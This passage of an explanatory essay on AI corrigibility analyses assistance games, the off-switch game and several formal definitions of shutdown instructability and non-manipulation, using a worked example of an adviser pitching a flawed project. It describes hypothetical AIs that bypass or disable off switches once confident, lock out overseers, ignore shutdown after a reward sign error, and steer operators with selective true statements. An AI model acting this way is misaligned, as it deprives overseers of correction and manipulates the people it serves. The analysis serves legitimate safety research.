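In the commenter's own example, an AI has a long list of experiences it could give someone to change how much she cares about cats relative to dogs. The first shifts her weight on cats by $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, the second by $+1/4$ or $-1/4$, and the $t$-th by $\pm 1/2^t$. Because $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, the AI could move her almost a full point toward cats by picking only cat experiences, or as far toward dogs by picking only dog experiences.

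If both directions get equal weight at every step, then after three experiences there are eight possible selves, at $\pm 7/8$, $\pm 5/8$, $\pm 3/8$ and $\pm 1/8$ from where she started. These average to 0. As the list of experiences gets longer, the selves spread evenly over the range from $-1$ to $+1$. Any reasonable way of combining them gives her present position, so the AI has little leeway to favour cats.

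This result depends entirely on the symmetry. Suppose instead that one big experience moves her a full point towards cats and nothing moves her towards dogs. If selves who have had the experience get weight $p$, the average shift is $p$. The commenter thinks it natural to treat "she has it eventually" and "she never has it" as equally likely, which gives 0.5. But $p$ might be 0.1 if creating the experience takes something strange and complicated, or 0.9 if shielding her from it does. Here $p$ comes from a prior over actions. Someone has to fix this weighting in advance, and nothing in the notion of manipulation settles which weighting is correct. With 0.5, the AI would also act on a degree of concern for cats that she would hold neither with the experience nor without it.

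The prior matters even more for a capable AI. If the weights follow the AI's search, and the search has already discarded all messages that don't work, most of the remaining options may be effective pitches. The weight on bold managers could then easily exceed a fifth. The weights therefore have to come from a source the AI can't influence by searching harder.

#### Where averaging helps and where it misleads

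Averaging can deal with the consultant, but the null policy couldn't. Christiano and colleagues would include in the set of possible worlds the different actions that an adversary might have taken. Most versions of the manager never hear a pitch as effective as this one, so they would want the AI to warn the manager who does. The AI would have to be about as sophisticated as the consultant, or at least able to reason in general terms about what the consultant is trying to do. It would also have to answer questions about what else the consultant might have done, and the appendix leaves open whether an AI that answers plain factual questions could do this.

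However, rare conditions aren't always harmful. Suppose people evolved to breathe one kind of atmosphere, and most of the other mixtures an AI could supply would slowly and imperceptibly drive them mad. Averaging over atmospheres would then treat madness as the proper outcome of deliberation. Christiano and colleagues would let the average be overridden by an argument that some condition is closest to the one people are adapted to. They explicitly refuse to favour a condition merely because it would happen by default, since the default may include other people's sophisticated manipulation, which is also the objection to the null policy.

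Good counsel can also be rare, and the vote can reject it for that reason. Facts cause little trouble, since in the commenter's version every future self can ask an honest AI about them. But if only one conversation in a thousand includes a moral argument that would change what the manager cares about for a good reason, the other 999 selves outvote the one who heard it, just as they outvote the paperclip enthusiast. They might listen if the AI told them about the argument, but we would still have to decide which arguments it should tell them about.

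Christiano and colleagues presented the approach in 2021 as a best guess that needed much more work. The commenter who reconstructed it calls it "quite cursed" and expects it to produce garbage with extremely capable AIs if people only ever delegate to later humans. The same commenter thinks it would be fine in practice, because people could delegate to an aligned AI before reaching that point. Another commenter recalls that Lukas Finnveden came to believe, after thinking further about the problem, that it was harder and that the sketch wouldn't be enough.

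### Whether the earlier self would trust the later one

In a reply to Byrnes, Demski offers a baseline that doesn't need an end point or an average. Demski calls a process that changes a person's mind legitimate if the person, before the change, would defer to the opinion they will hold after it.

The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says how people should regard their own future beliefs:

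$$P_{\text{now}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{later}}(X) = r\big) = r.$$

If you learned only that you will later give $X$ a probability of $r$, you should give it that probability now. Demski compares this with a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but would copy it if they were playing the same position. You only have to trust your future opinion more than your present one; it doesn't have to be correct, or even an improvement in every case.

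The manager now thinks his project is sound with probability 0.6. If he learned that a careful explanation would leave him certain that it was sound, he would be certain now. A slick presentation might leave him 90% confident that the project was sound, whether or not it was. Knowing this, he would still say 0.6, so the change is illegitimate. For the pitch, the test has to cover values, so it asks whether he would let the self who likes flawed launches decide for him. That self always launches, which is worth −2 by his present values, so he would do better to halt. But he may well trust the self who comes out of the month of reading he asked for. The null policy gave that month and the pitch the same score of 0.02, but the legitimacy test distinguishes them. Similarly, Harms could refuse the stories about pigs, while someone who suspects that they care too little about animals could ask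 to hear them.

The reflection principle has well-known exceptions. You should expect to be less accurate next month about what you had for lunch today, and you shouldn't defer to yourself when you are drunk or have been gaslit. Demski treats these cases as examples of illegitimate change. He finds the concept of legitimacy more useful than that of manipulation for deciding what an AI should avoid, because many people refuse heroin even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more. But he offers the word as convenient terminology, not as a theory. What makes a change legitimate is still an open question, and he expects the answer to be as complex as human values.

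The result depends on how much the earlier self knows about the AI's method. Suppose the slick presentation consists of true facts, but the AI has picked only the favourable ones. The manager will trust the confidence he ends up with if he believes his adviser is balanced, but not if he knows how it chose its facts. A notion that uses his actual opinion therefore counts any manipulator who hides the method as acceptable. Using his informed opinion instead requires somebody to understand what the AI is doing and tell him honestly.

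Human therapy raises the same difficulty. One commenter under Byrnes's post argues that consent can turn manipulation into guidance, as in therapy or life coaching. Another replies that many people, even outside cults, agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. People consent based on how they expect to change, and their consent doesn't cover everything the therapist may later do.

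Small steps can also add up. The manager might trust any later self whose valuation of a flawed launch is within one point of his own. Twenty-five such steps take him from −20 to +5, producing a self the first would never have trusted, even though each self trusted the next. Christiano and colleagues accept a similar risk in their chain of delegates because, they argue, people already shape their later selves day by day without any AI. That is a fair reply for ordinary drift, but a weaker one if a capable AI can foresee the whole sequence and choose each step for its eventual result.

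Another question is who decides whether a change was legitimate. Demski expects an AI built around this idea to value correction from people whose judgement it considers legitimate, because cutting them off would lose information. He calls this corrigible only in a weak sense. If the AI considers a correction illegitimate, it has no such reason to accept it, and the AI's judgement could be mistaken.

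### What each baseline gives up

| Baseline | Excludes the pitch? | Permits valuable counsel? | Survives a more capable AI? | Trainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null policy | Yes | **Facts only** | Partly, since inaction becomes a stranger comparison | Partly |
| Ideal reflection | Yes, if the method counts too | Yes | Only if reflection has a definite result | **No** |
| Aggregated future selves | Yes, if such pitches are rare | Mostly | Depends on the prior | **No** |
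| Legitimate deliberation | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the earlier self knows | **Not yet** |

Developers could estimate the null policy by withholding the AI from a random group of users for a while and then asking everyone the same questions about what they value, much as Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group to measure changes of opinion. The results would be averages over many people, so they would help little with a single operator or with someone who has relied on the AI for years. They would also cover only stated values. In addition, Byrnes has no good idea how to give the kind of AI he studies a motive as abstract as Harms's distinction between values and plans. Still, the null policy could produce some usable data. Its main drawback is that it would make the AI less helpful, mostly to people who ask for help with their values or for protection from others.

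Developers can observe neither ideal reflection nor all the lives someone might have led, so a comparison with either baseline would have to rely on a model's prediction. If that model is the AI being trained, it supplies part of the standard by which developers judge it. Its predictions also become harder to check the further they go beyond what people have observed.

Legitimacy is closer to something developers could collect data on, because they can ask a person before a conversation whether she would trust the opinions she might have after it. Demski proposes going further by training an AI to predict how a slower, trusted process would change people's minds. Asking the person is easy, but her answer is only as reliable as the description of the conversation she gets beforehand. For the conversations that matter most, the AI may be the only one able to write that description.

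## Judging notions in which the AI learns what the person wants

A baseline helps only if someone can work out what the person would want without the AI's influence. In another family of notions, the AI has to work that out. Its goal is to give the person what she wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats her decisions as evidence. It would accept a shutdown because her request for one suggests that continuing would be bad for her.

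Researchers model this with assistance games, in which a person and an AI receive the same payoff, the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. Unlike the indifferent AIs above, an AI in such a game has a payoff that depends on the person's decision. Researchers hope it will want her to decide well, and will therefore leave the decision to her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. The AI in the paper has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

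To put the manager into this game, we have to swap what he and the AI know. He now knows whether the project is sound, while the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to its being sound. Launching without asking is worth −2 to the AI, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits, the manager lets a sound project through and stops a flawed one, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ and the AI chooses it.

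More generally, let $U$ be the value of the action to the person. If she always decides correctly, waiting beats the AI's best alternative by

$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is the gain over switching off, here 6, and the second is the gain over acting at once, here 8. Neither can be negative, because free advice from someone who knows the answer can't make a decision worse. Both are positive if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

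The result holds only if the person's decision is connected to the action's value. If the manager approved projects at random with probability $p$, waiting would be worth $-2p$, and the AI would do at least as well by switching itself off.

An AI with this goal also has a reason to give counsel. In the original example, where only the AI knows whether the project is sound, explaining raises the payoff from 0 to 5.4, so the AI would explain. But if it can act only through the manager, it would do better to pitch just the sound projects, which is worth 6 even by the manager's original values. Assistance games usually treat the person's utility as fixed, so they don't count the manager's new taste for flawed launches as a loss. This counts against the notion on non-vacuity even if we don't question whether the person decides well.

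### Allowing for mistakes

Go back to the manager who knows about the project, and suppose he makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the project is sound or flawed. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 + 0.4e \times (-20) = 6 - 14e.$$

This value is 5.3 when the error rate is 5%, so the AI still waits. If the error rate is above about 43%, the value is negative and the AI would rather switch itself off.

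An AI that is more confident about the project tolerates much less error from the manager. If it is 99% sure the project is sound, launching without asking is worth $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 20 = 9.7$. Waiting for a manager who errs 5% of the time is worth about 9.4, so the AI launches without asking.

| Probability the AI gives to a sound project | Value of launching without asking | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
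|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

The manager is equally reliable in every row, so the AI defers less only because it has learned more. That is a bad sign for robustness to capability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, an AI that is certain what the person wants defers only if she never makes a mistake. They don't regard this as a fault in every situation. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool knows what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

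For an AI whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they derive a formula for the incentive to wait:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ measures how strongly the person's probability of approving an action rises with the action's value, and $P(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large if the AI is uncertain and her approval depends strongly on the action's value. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any AI belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the AI's choice.

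Designers could try to keep the AI deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with an AI that gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Past a certain point, extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

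### What happens once the AI has learned enough

In the model, the person's decision about the off switch is also the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the AI might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. If the AI could investigate the manager's project and be wrong only 1% of the time, locking him out and investigating would be worth $6 - 14 \times 0.01 = 5.86$, compared with 5.3 for waiting for a manager who errs 5% of the time.

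Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is uncertain about its goal defers only while people know something about that goal that it doesn't. The AI can do better by learning what they know, and after that it has no reason to defer.

That would matter less if the AI always learned the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI whose makers believe it is optimising their preferences. It actually intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is only unsure which colour that is. Its makers could correct it about the colour, but an objection to paperclips wouldn't fit any possibility it is considering.

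In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how obedience changes as an AI learns from a series of orders. They prove that the best possible AI obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by inferring her preferences and sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one. In their simulations, the AI chose among ten actions, each with ten features that the person might care about. An AI that inferred her preferences satisfied them better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed less over time.

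When the simulated AI's model left out features that the person cared about, the AI disobeyed too often and could serve her worse than a blindly obedient AI would. Including irrelevant features made it more obedient than it needed to be, but it still served her better than a blindly obedient AI. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an AI a model with too many features rather than too few.

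Even with a good model, the AI may not be able to infer someone's goal from their choices. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on this inference that arises whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. For example, suppose one goal has a single best action and a rival goal has two best actions, including that one. If the AI starts with even odds and sees a perfectly rational person take the shared action, its belief in the first goal rises only to two thirds, assuming that people choose evenly between equally good actions. If the person actually has the rival goal, the AI has become more confident in the wrong answer.

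#### Errors the AI doesn't know it could have

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines an AI with a programming error. One of its actions is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, depending on her preferences. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a sign error, which makes it read the −50 as +54. A faulty AI takes the action whatever she orders, because no preference it considers possible would make the action bad. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the action is worth −50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, more than the AI's good behaviour in the other cases can make up for.

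Giving the person an off switch changes nothing, because when she presses it, the faulty AI learns nothing that would give it a reason to stop. Hard-wiring the AI to obey the switch makes the game worth 0.9 to her, if the AI can't bypass the switch. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small separate module that engineers can verify, so that it works even if the AI's values, beliefs or categories are wrong.

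Milli and colleagues propose a way for an AI to notice that its model is wrong. The AI obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether its model could have made sense of each order on its own. If the model often fails this check, the AI stays obedient. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders helped an AI with missing features and did not harm one with a correct model. But Carey describes an AI that would pass such a test and still fail its owner. It treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it seems to predict her orders perfectly. Once the trial ends, it always takes the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the AI will then ignore every shutdown request.

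#### Whether an AI that knows better should act

Some defenders of assistance games answer that fully updated deference isn't a problem. They argue that if an AI knows what people want better than people can tell it, people would be better off if it acted on that knowledge. Asking it to keep deferring would require a rational agent never to draw the obvious conclusion from its evidence.

Within the model this reply is correct, because the AI's payoff is the person's utility and its beliefs are well founded. Real designers want an off switch mostly for cases where one of these assumptions fails. Suppose that only 70% of the projects the AI considers 99% likely to be sound are sound. Launching them without asking is then worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ each, while waiting for the manager who errs 5% of the time is worth about 6.35. Compared with waiting, launching without asking gains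 0.3 per project if the AI's confidence is justified and loses 5.35 if it isn't. Always waiting is therefore better unless the chance of such overconfidence is below about 5%.

An AI that took this chance into account would also choose to wait, so the calculation isn't an objection to uncertainty itself. But as Carey's example shows, designers can't rely on the AI to doubt the right things. The manager also can't tell an AI that overrules him because it is right from one that is confidently wrong.

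The AI's interest in persuasion also changes once it stops learning. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that regards both its goal and its own competence as settled. People's power to overrule it can then only hinder it. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to remove people, but it may gain by making them less likely to overrule it. Doing so need not harm anyone, and any harm to the few people who hold that power would count for little in the total welfare of everyone. An AI that expects oversight to correct some of its mistakes has a reason to preserve that oversight, so the off-switch result protects the operator from manipulation only while the AI thinks she may still catch it in an error.

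### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person may then do better not to wait.

In their main example, a user wants help deleting files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and her AI knows whether the code it has written suits 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

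| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **User has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **User has version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user can base her decision only on her version. On 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she stops it, and on 2.0 it is +2, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is 1. They do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code. The expected payoff is then $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, because she can infer from the AI's waiting that it has new-version code. She could not infer this if the AI also waited with old-version code instead of bypassing her.

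Garber and colleagues find that telling the user more, a seemingly natural fix for this, can make the AI defer less. In another version of the example there are three operating systems. If the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the AI always waits. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one of its two kinds of code without asking, and her expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

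Communication has similar effects. If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, always waiting is among the best plans. But if it can tell the user only part of what it has observed, letting it communicate slightly more can make it wait less often. An extra message allows the code to be run in a new combination of cases, and the best combination may require the AI to act alone in some cases where it used to wait. Proposals to make an AI deferential by having it report more therefore need some assurance that the reports are complete. That assurance becomes harder to give as the AI comes to know more than a person could read.

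Garber and colleagues also study a user who doesn't think about why the AI is waiting. More information can make such a user's decisions worse, so an AI that sincerely aims at her utility could have an incentive to withhold information when it can choose what to show her.

In all these games, the less deferential plan gives the person a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues still find it worrying, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. Their games also last only one round and don't show how often cases like the file example arise in practice. As in the original result, asking the user carries no penalty. If it did, a confident AI would have another reason not to ask. At 99% confidence, even a manager who never errs adds only 0.2 to the value of launching, so the AI would go ahead without asking if the delay reduced that value by 0.3.

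### Whose preferences to satisfy when they change

Assistance games assume a fixed utility function for the AI to learn, and an uninfluenceable learning process requires something similar. If the AI can change what a person wants, it has to be told which of her preferences to satisfy, even if it knows all of them.

Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process in their 2024 paper, which is also the source of the example of Bob and the conspiracy content. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic version has a separate reward function for each state of mind $\theta$, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so an objective for the AI has to specify which $\theta$'s reward function scores each step.

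The paper compares eight objectives. The table applies them to the original adviser, which can stay silent, explain, or give the pitch. The example assumes that the manager's values would stay the same if the AI did nothing, that hearing the pitch is not bad for him in itself, and that $\theta$ covers only how he values outcomes.

| Objective | Whose values score the result | What the adviser does |
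|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His values at each moment | Gives the pitch (8) |
| Final reward | His values at the end | Gives the pitch (8) |
| Initial reward | His values at the start | Explains (5.4) |
| Natural shifts reward | The values he would have had if the AI did nothing | Explains (5.4) |
| Constrained real-time reward | His values at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Explains (5.4) |
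| Myopic reward | His present values, counting only the current step | Has no preference, as the launch comes later |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers pick | Depends on the set they pick |
| ParetoUD | All the values he could come to have | Explains (5.4) |

Carroll and colleagues introduce ParetoUD, the cautious objective that left the AI doing nothing in Bob's case. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if no possible self would prefer inaction to it. Among these policies, the AI picks one that can't be replaced by another that is better for some selves and worse for none.

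Four of the eight objectives give the right answer here, but the paper's finding is that each of the eight fails in at least one of a small set of examples.

Real-time reward fails because it rewards the AI for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second. If the second state allows a higher average reward in the long run than the AI can otherwise achieve, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always push the person into it. In the manager example, the pitch raises the reward per project from 5.4 to 8. Even if hearing the pitch first caused him a loss of 20, the AI would make that up within eight projects. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue something close to this objective, because they count clicks as users make them. Final reward has the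 same fault in a stronger form.

Scoring everything by a person's initial values can lock those values in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. It can also give the AI an incentive to change someone's values in order to satisfy the old ones. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. If the AI motivates him to become one, he comes to hate it. An AI that serves his initial values keeps him writing anyway, even though each step is worth −10 by his new values. Using the values Derek would have had without the AI doesn't help, because he would have kept the ambition. That approach also rules out the AI helping people reach better values than they would have reached by themselves.

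The constrained objective forbids influence directly, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing. In the table, the adviser explains only because the example leaves beliefs out of $\theta$. The paper includes beliefs in $\theta$, which would make the explanation forbidden influence, so the adviser would have to stay silent. ParetoUD also allows only inaction whenever the person's possible selves disagree enough.

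Myopic reward removes plans that take several steps, but an AI can still influence people in a single step. Clickbait gets a click now and disillusions users later, and an AI that looks only one step ahead will always choose it. A longer horizon would let the AI take the later disillusionment into account, which was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. But it would also give the AI more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. No choice of horizon avoids all unwanted influence. This part of the paper bears most directly on robustness to capability, because capable systems can plan further ahead.

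#### How far the finding goes

The conclusion that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious is well supported for most of them, but it depends partly on judgements that don't follow from the mathematics. For example, many people would want a friend to encourage Derek's ambition, and might not mind an AI doing the same. Privileged reward is also a special case, because Carroll and colleagues find nothing wrong with it if the designers pick values that lead to good behaviour. They show that picking such values is hard, and that an AI serving them may still move the person away from those values.

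ParetoUD's caution doesn't prevent manipulation in the manager's case. Suppose the AI can also choose to use the pitch only for sound projects. That policy is worth 6 to both the cautious manager and the bold one, compared with 5.4 for the explanation, so ParetoUD would select it even though it is clearly manipulation. Now suppose the cautious manager minds being worked on, and subtract 2 from his score each time he hears the pitch. He then values the policy at 4.8 and prefers the explanation, but the bold manager still values it at 6. Both selves still prefer the selective pitch to silence, and neither policy beats the other for both of them, so ParetoUD would accept either. An objective can therefore be too restrictive about Bob and too permissive about the manager. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people directly score a change from one set of values to another. This might exclude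 the selective pitch, but someone would still have to decide which self's judgment of the change counts.

The paper gives evidence of a trade-off between non-vacuity and helpfulness among eight objectives, using examples small enough to solve by hand. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and they don't prove that every possible objective faces the trade-off. All eight objectives score what happens to the world and the person, so the comparison doesn't cover notions that classify AIs by what they are trying to do, such as aiming only at understanding. The paper also doesn't test whether a notion that handled its examples could be trained, because it assumes that the AI already knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change the person's reward function.

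That assumption makes the finding more damaging to the hope behind assistance games. Milli and Carey describe AIs that fail because they learned the wrong thing, and better data or a richer model might have prevented some of those failures, but the AI that converts Bob has nothing left to learn about him. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count, and they think an AI might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

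## Judging notions built from separate duties or from human power

Even if an AI knew every preference a person could have, someone would still have to choose which ones it serves. Three constructions try to keep that choice small. Two give the AI a list of duties, such as obeying a request to shut down, and include theorems about what an AI that follows the list will do. The third, by Max Harms, gives the AI the single goal of increasing people's power to correct it.

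### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. Let $H=0$ mean that the person asks for shutdown and $S=0$ mean that the AI and all its subagents shut down. Let $o$ be the information the person has when she decides whether to ask. $U$ is her utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility she would get from a shutdown.

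- *Obedience* means that the AI always shuts down when she asks, whatever led her to ask: $P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- *Vigilance* means that she asks whenever shutdown would be better for her in expectation, given her information and what the AI will really do: if $E^\pi[U \mid o] < E^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid o]$, then $H=0$. She may also ask more often than she needs to. The AI has to ensure that she is always vigilant.
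- *Caution* means that shutting down does not leave her below the neutral level in expectation: $E^\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

Caution closes a loophole that would let an AI make itself so indispensable that switching it off would be a disaster. A vigilant person would have no reason to ask for such an AI to be switched off.

A short proof shows that such an AI benefits the person. When shutdown would be better for her, she asks for it and the AI complies, so she gets the shutdown outcome. In all other situations, the AI's behaviour is at least as good for her as shutdown. Averaging over both kinds of situation gives $E^\pi[U] \ge E^\pi[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

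In the chatbot example, a policy of leaving the user's decision alone and then obeying it has an expected utility of 1/2, as it would if half of users valued the conversation at 1 and the other half valued it at −1 and ended it, getting 0. Carey and Everitt compare this with a chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. The manipulation and the disobedience cancel out, so this chatbot also shuts down whenever it should, but it isn't shutdown instructable. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would be worth −1 to her.

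#### What the definition lets through

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows manipulation unrelated to shutdown. An AI could influence someone's mood, preferences or other instructions, as long as it did enough good to outweigh the harm. In their example, an AI cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The definition would even allow an AI to manipulate someone into being vigilant.

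The manager's case shows that the gap also affects the decision the definition is supposed to protect. If "halt" counts as the request for shutdown, then after the ordinary pitch the manager launches even though launching is worth −2 by his earlier values, so he isn't vigilant and the definition excludes the pitch. But by his later values, launching is worth +8 and he is perfectly vigilant. The definition uses a single $U$ and doesn't specify whether it represents his earlier or later values.

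Now suppose we use his earlier values, and the AI gives the pitch only when the project is sound. Launching is then worth +10 whenever he hears the pitch, so he has no need to halt. If he doesn't hear it, the project is flawed and he halts. He is vigilant in both cases, so this AI is shutdown instructable even though it manipulates him.

The definition can also be too strict about honest advice, because vigilance has to hold with probability one. Suppose the manager misreads the explanation of one flawed project in a thousand and launches it. This reduces the value of the explanation by only $0.4 \times 0.001 \times 20 = 0.008$, but the AI is no longer shutdown instructable, while a silent AI still is because the manager halts when he hears nothing. Carey and Everitt defend the strictness because any lapse leaves some case in which the person loses out by failing to control the AI. But when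 people sometimes misread explanations, requiring perfect vigilance can rule out an AI that explains and accept one that stays silent.

#### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2020 that people want AIs to be corrigible mainly so that the AIs don't get in their way. He called an AI *non-obstructive* if switching it on leaves a person no worse off than leaving it off, for every goal in some broad set of goals the person might have. He illustrated manipulation with someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with a blue pair whatever they preferred at first.

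Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of the person's goals and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. The equivalence doesn't include caution, so a non-obstructive AI can still make itself indispensable.

The limit to changes that preserve vigilance affects whether the selective pitch passes. Suppose the manager wanted never to launch anything, so each launch was worth −1 to him, but the pitch still persuaded him to launch. An AI that gave the pitch for sound projects would leave him with $0.6 \times (-1) = -0.6$, compared with 0 if it were off. Turner's broader version therefore excludes the selective pitch. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a manager who launches when he would do better to halt isn't vigilant. The explanation passes under both versions, because this manager would listen to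 it and halt.

Turner's version thus does better on non-vacuity, but applying it requires knowing what the manager would have done with goals he has never had. Turner accepts that nobody can work this out and offers the idea as a tool for analysis, not as a way to build an AI. Turner's version also lets unrelated benefits offset the harm from manipulation. If the adviser's other work were worth 1 per project to the manager whatever his goals, the manager would end up at +0.4 and the selective pitch would pass.

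Carey and Everitt's algorithm for shutdown instructability maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. It succeeds by definition if some policy meets them. But vigilance and caution both depend on what the person truly values, so developers would need substitutes for them. For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest penalising large or irreversible side effects, which doesn't require precise knowledge of the person's values.

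### Five duties in strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a framework around substitutes of this kind. It extends the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, in which the person and the AI each know things that the other doesn't. The AI has the same three options as in the original game, and it can also send a message. It has five separate scores, in order of priority:

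| Duty | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in how well a set of other goals could be met, compared with doing nothing |
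| Task | The ordinary task reward, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The AI maximises a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$ of these scores. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on lower duties can outweigh breaking a higher one. For example, $B=20$ covers the manager's payoffs, and if the impact score is always 0 or −1, weights of 110, 70, 60, 50 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Lying then lowers the sum by $2 \times 60 = 120$, while lower impact and a better task result could add at most $50 + 40 = 90$.

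Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. The proof shows that if a policy sometimes breaks a duty, replacing the breach with permitted behaviour raises the total reward. The AI earns the reward for waiting whatever the person then decides, so the result holds even if the person is irrational. This reward also removes the incentive that Garber and colleagues found for an AI to bypass a rational user. In their file example, an AI that couldn't describe its code would now always wait, leaving the user 0.75 worse off.

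#### Corrigible without being beneficial

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. Suppose the AI's action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A fully corrigible AI waits for approval, gets it, and acts, so the outcome is worth −2 and the AI is not beneficial. If the action is worth 0.5 and shutdown 0, an AI that disables its switch and acts at once is beneficial but not corrigible.

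To prove that the five duties benefit people, Nayebi applies the theorem by Carey and Everitt, assuming that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm. Carey and Everitt required the AI to keep the overseer vigilant, but Nayebi treats vigilance as a property of the overseer. The proof therefore doesn't cover an AI that talks its overseer out of a needed shutdown, unless one of the five duties already prevents this.

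#### Manipulation by true statements

Truthfulness alone doesn't prevent it. Once the AI has satisfied the first four duties, it chooses the remaining true message with the highest expected task reward, given how the person will respond. Nayebi states this in the proof. If the AI's task reward were 1 for each launch, it would pick the true framing most likely to win approval. Even if its reward were the manager's own payoff, it would prefer the selective pitch, worth 6, to the explanation, worth 5.4, provided the pitch contained only true sentences.

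Nayebi concedes in an appendix that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. The framework relies on the low-impact duty to rule this out. In the workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026), Nayebi says the impact score blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which other goals the score covers.

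One goal in the workshop version concerns shutdown, and its formula uses the highest probability of shutdown that any behaviour by the AI's surroundings could bring about. This formula is too weak to exclude manipulation. If the AI talks an operator out of pressing the button, the number doesn't change, because she could still press it. Nayebi's commentary, however, describes a penalty for any change the AI causes in the probability of a press, which would discourage good counsel as much as manipulation. If an operator would press with probability 0.5, an honest warning that raises this to 0.9 would incur the same penalty as a slanted message that lowers it to 0.1.

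The impact score may even give the AI a new reason to steer people. The AI's impact depends partly on the person's answer, since an approved action changes more than a rejected one. If launching a project used up money that other goals depended on, the AI would lose 50 points under the weights above and gain at most 10 when the manager approved the launch. It would then score higher by choosing true sentences that led the manager to halt the project, even if the project was sound.

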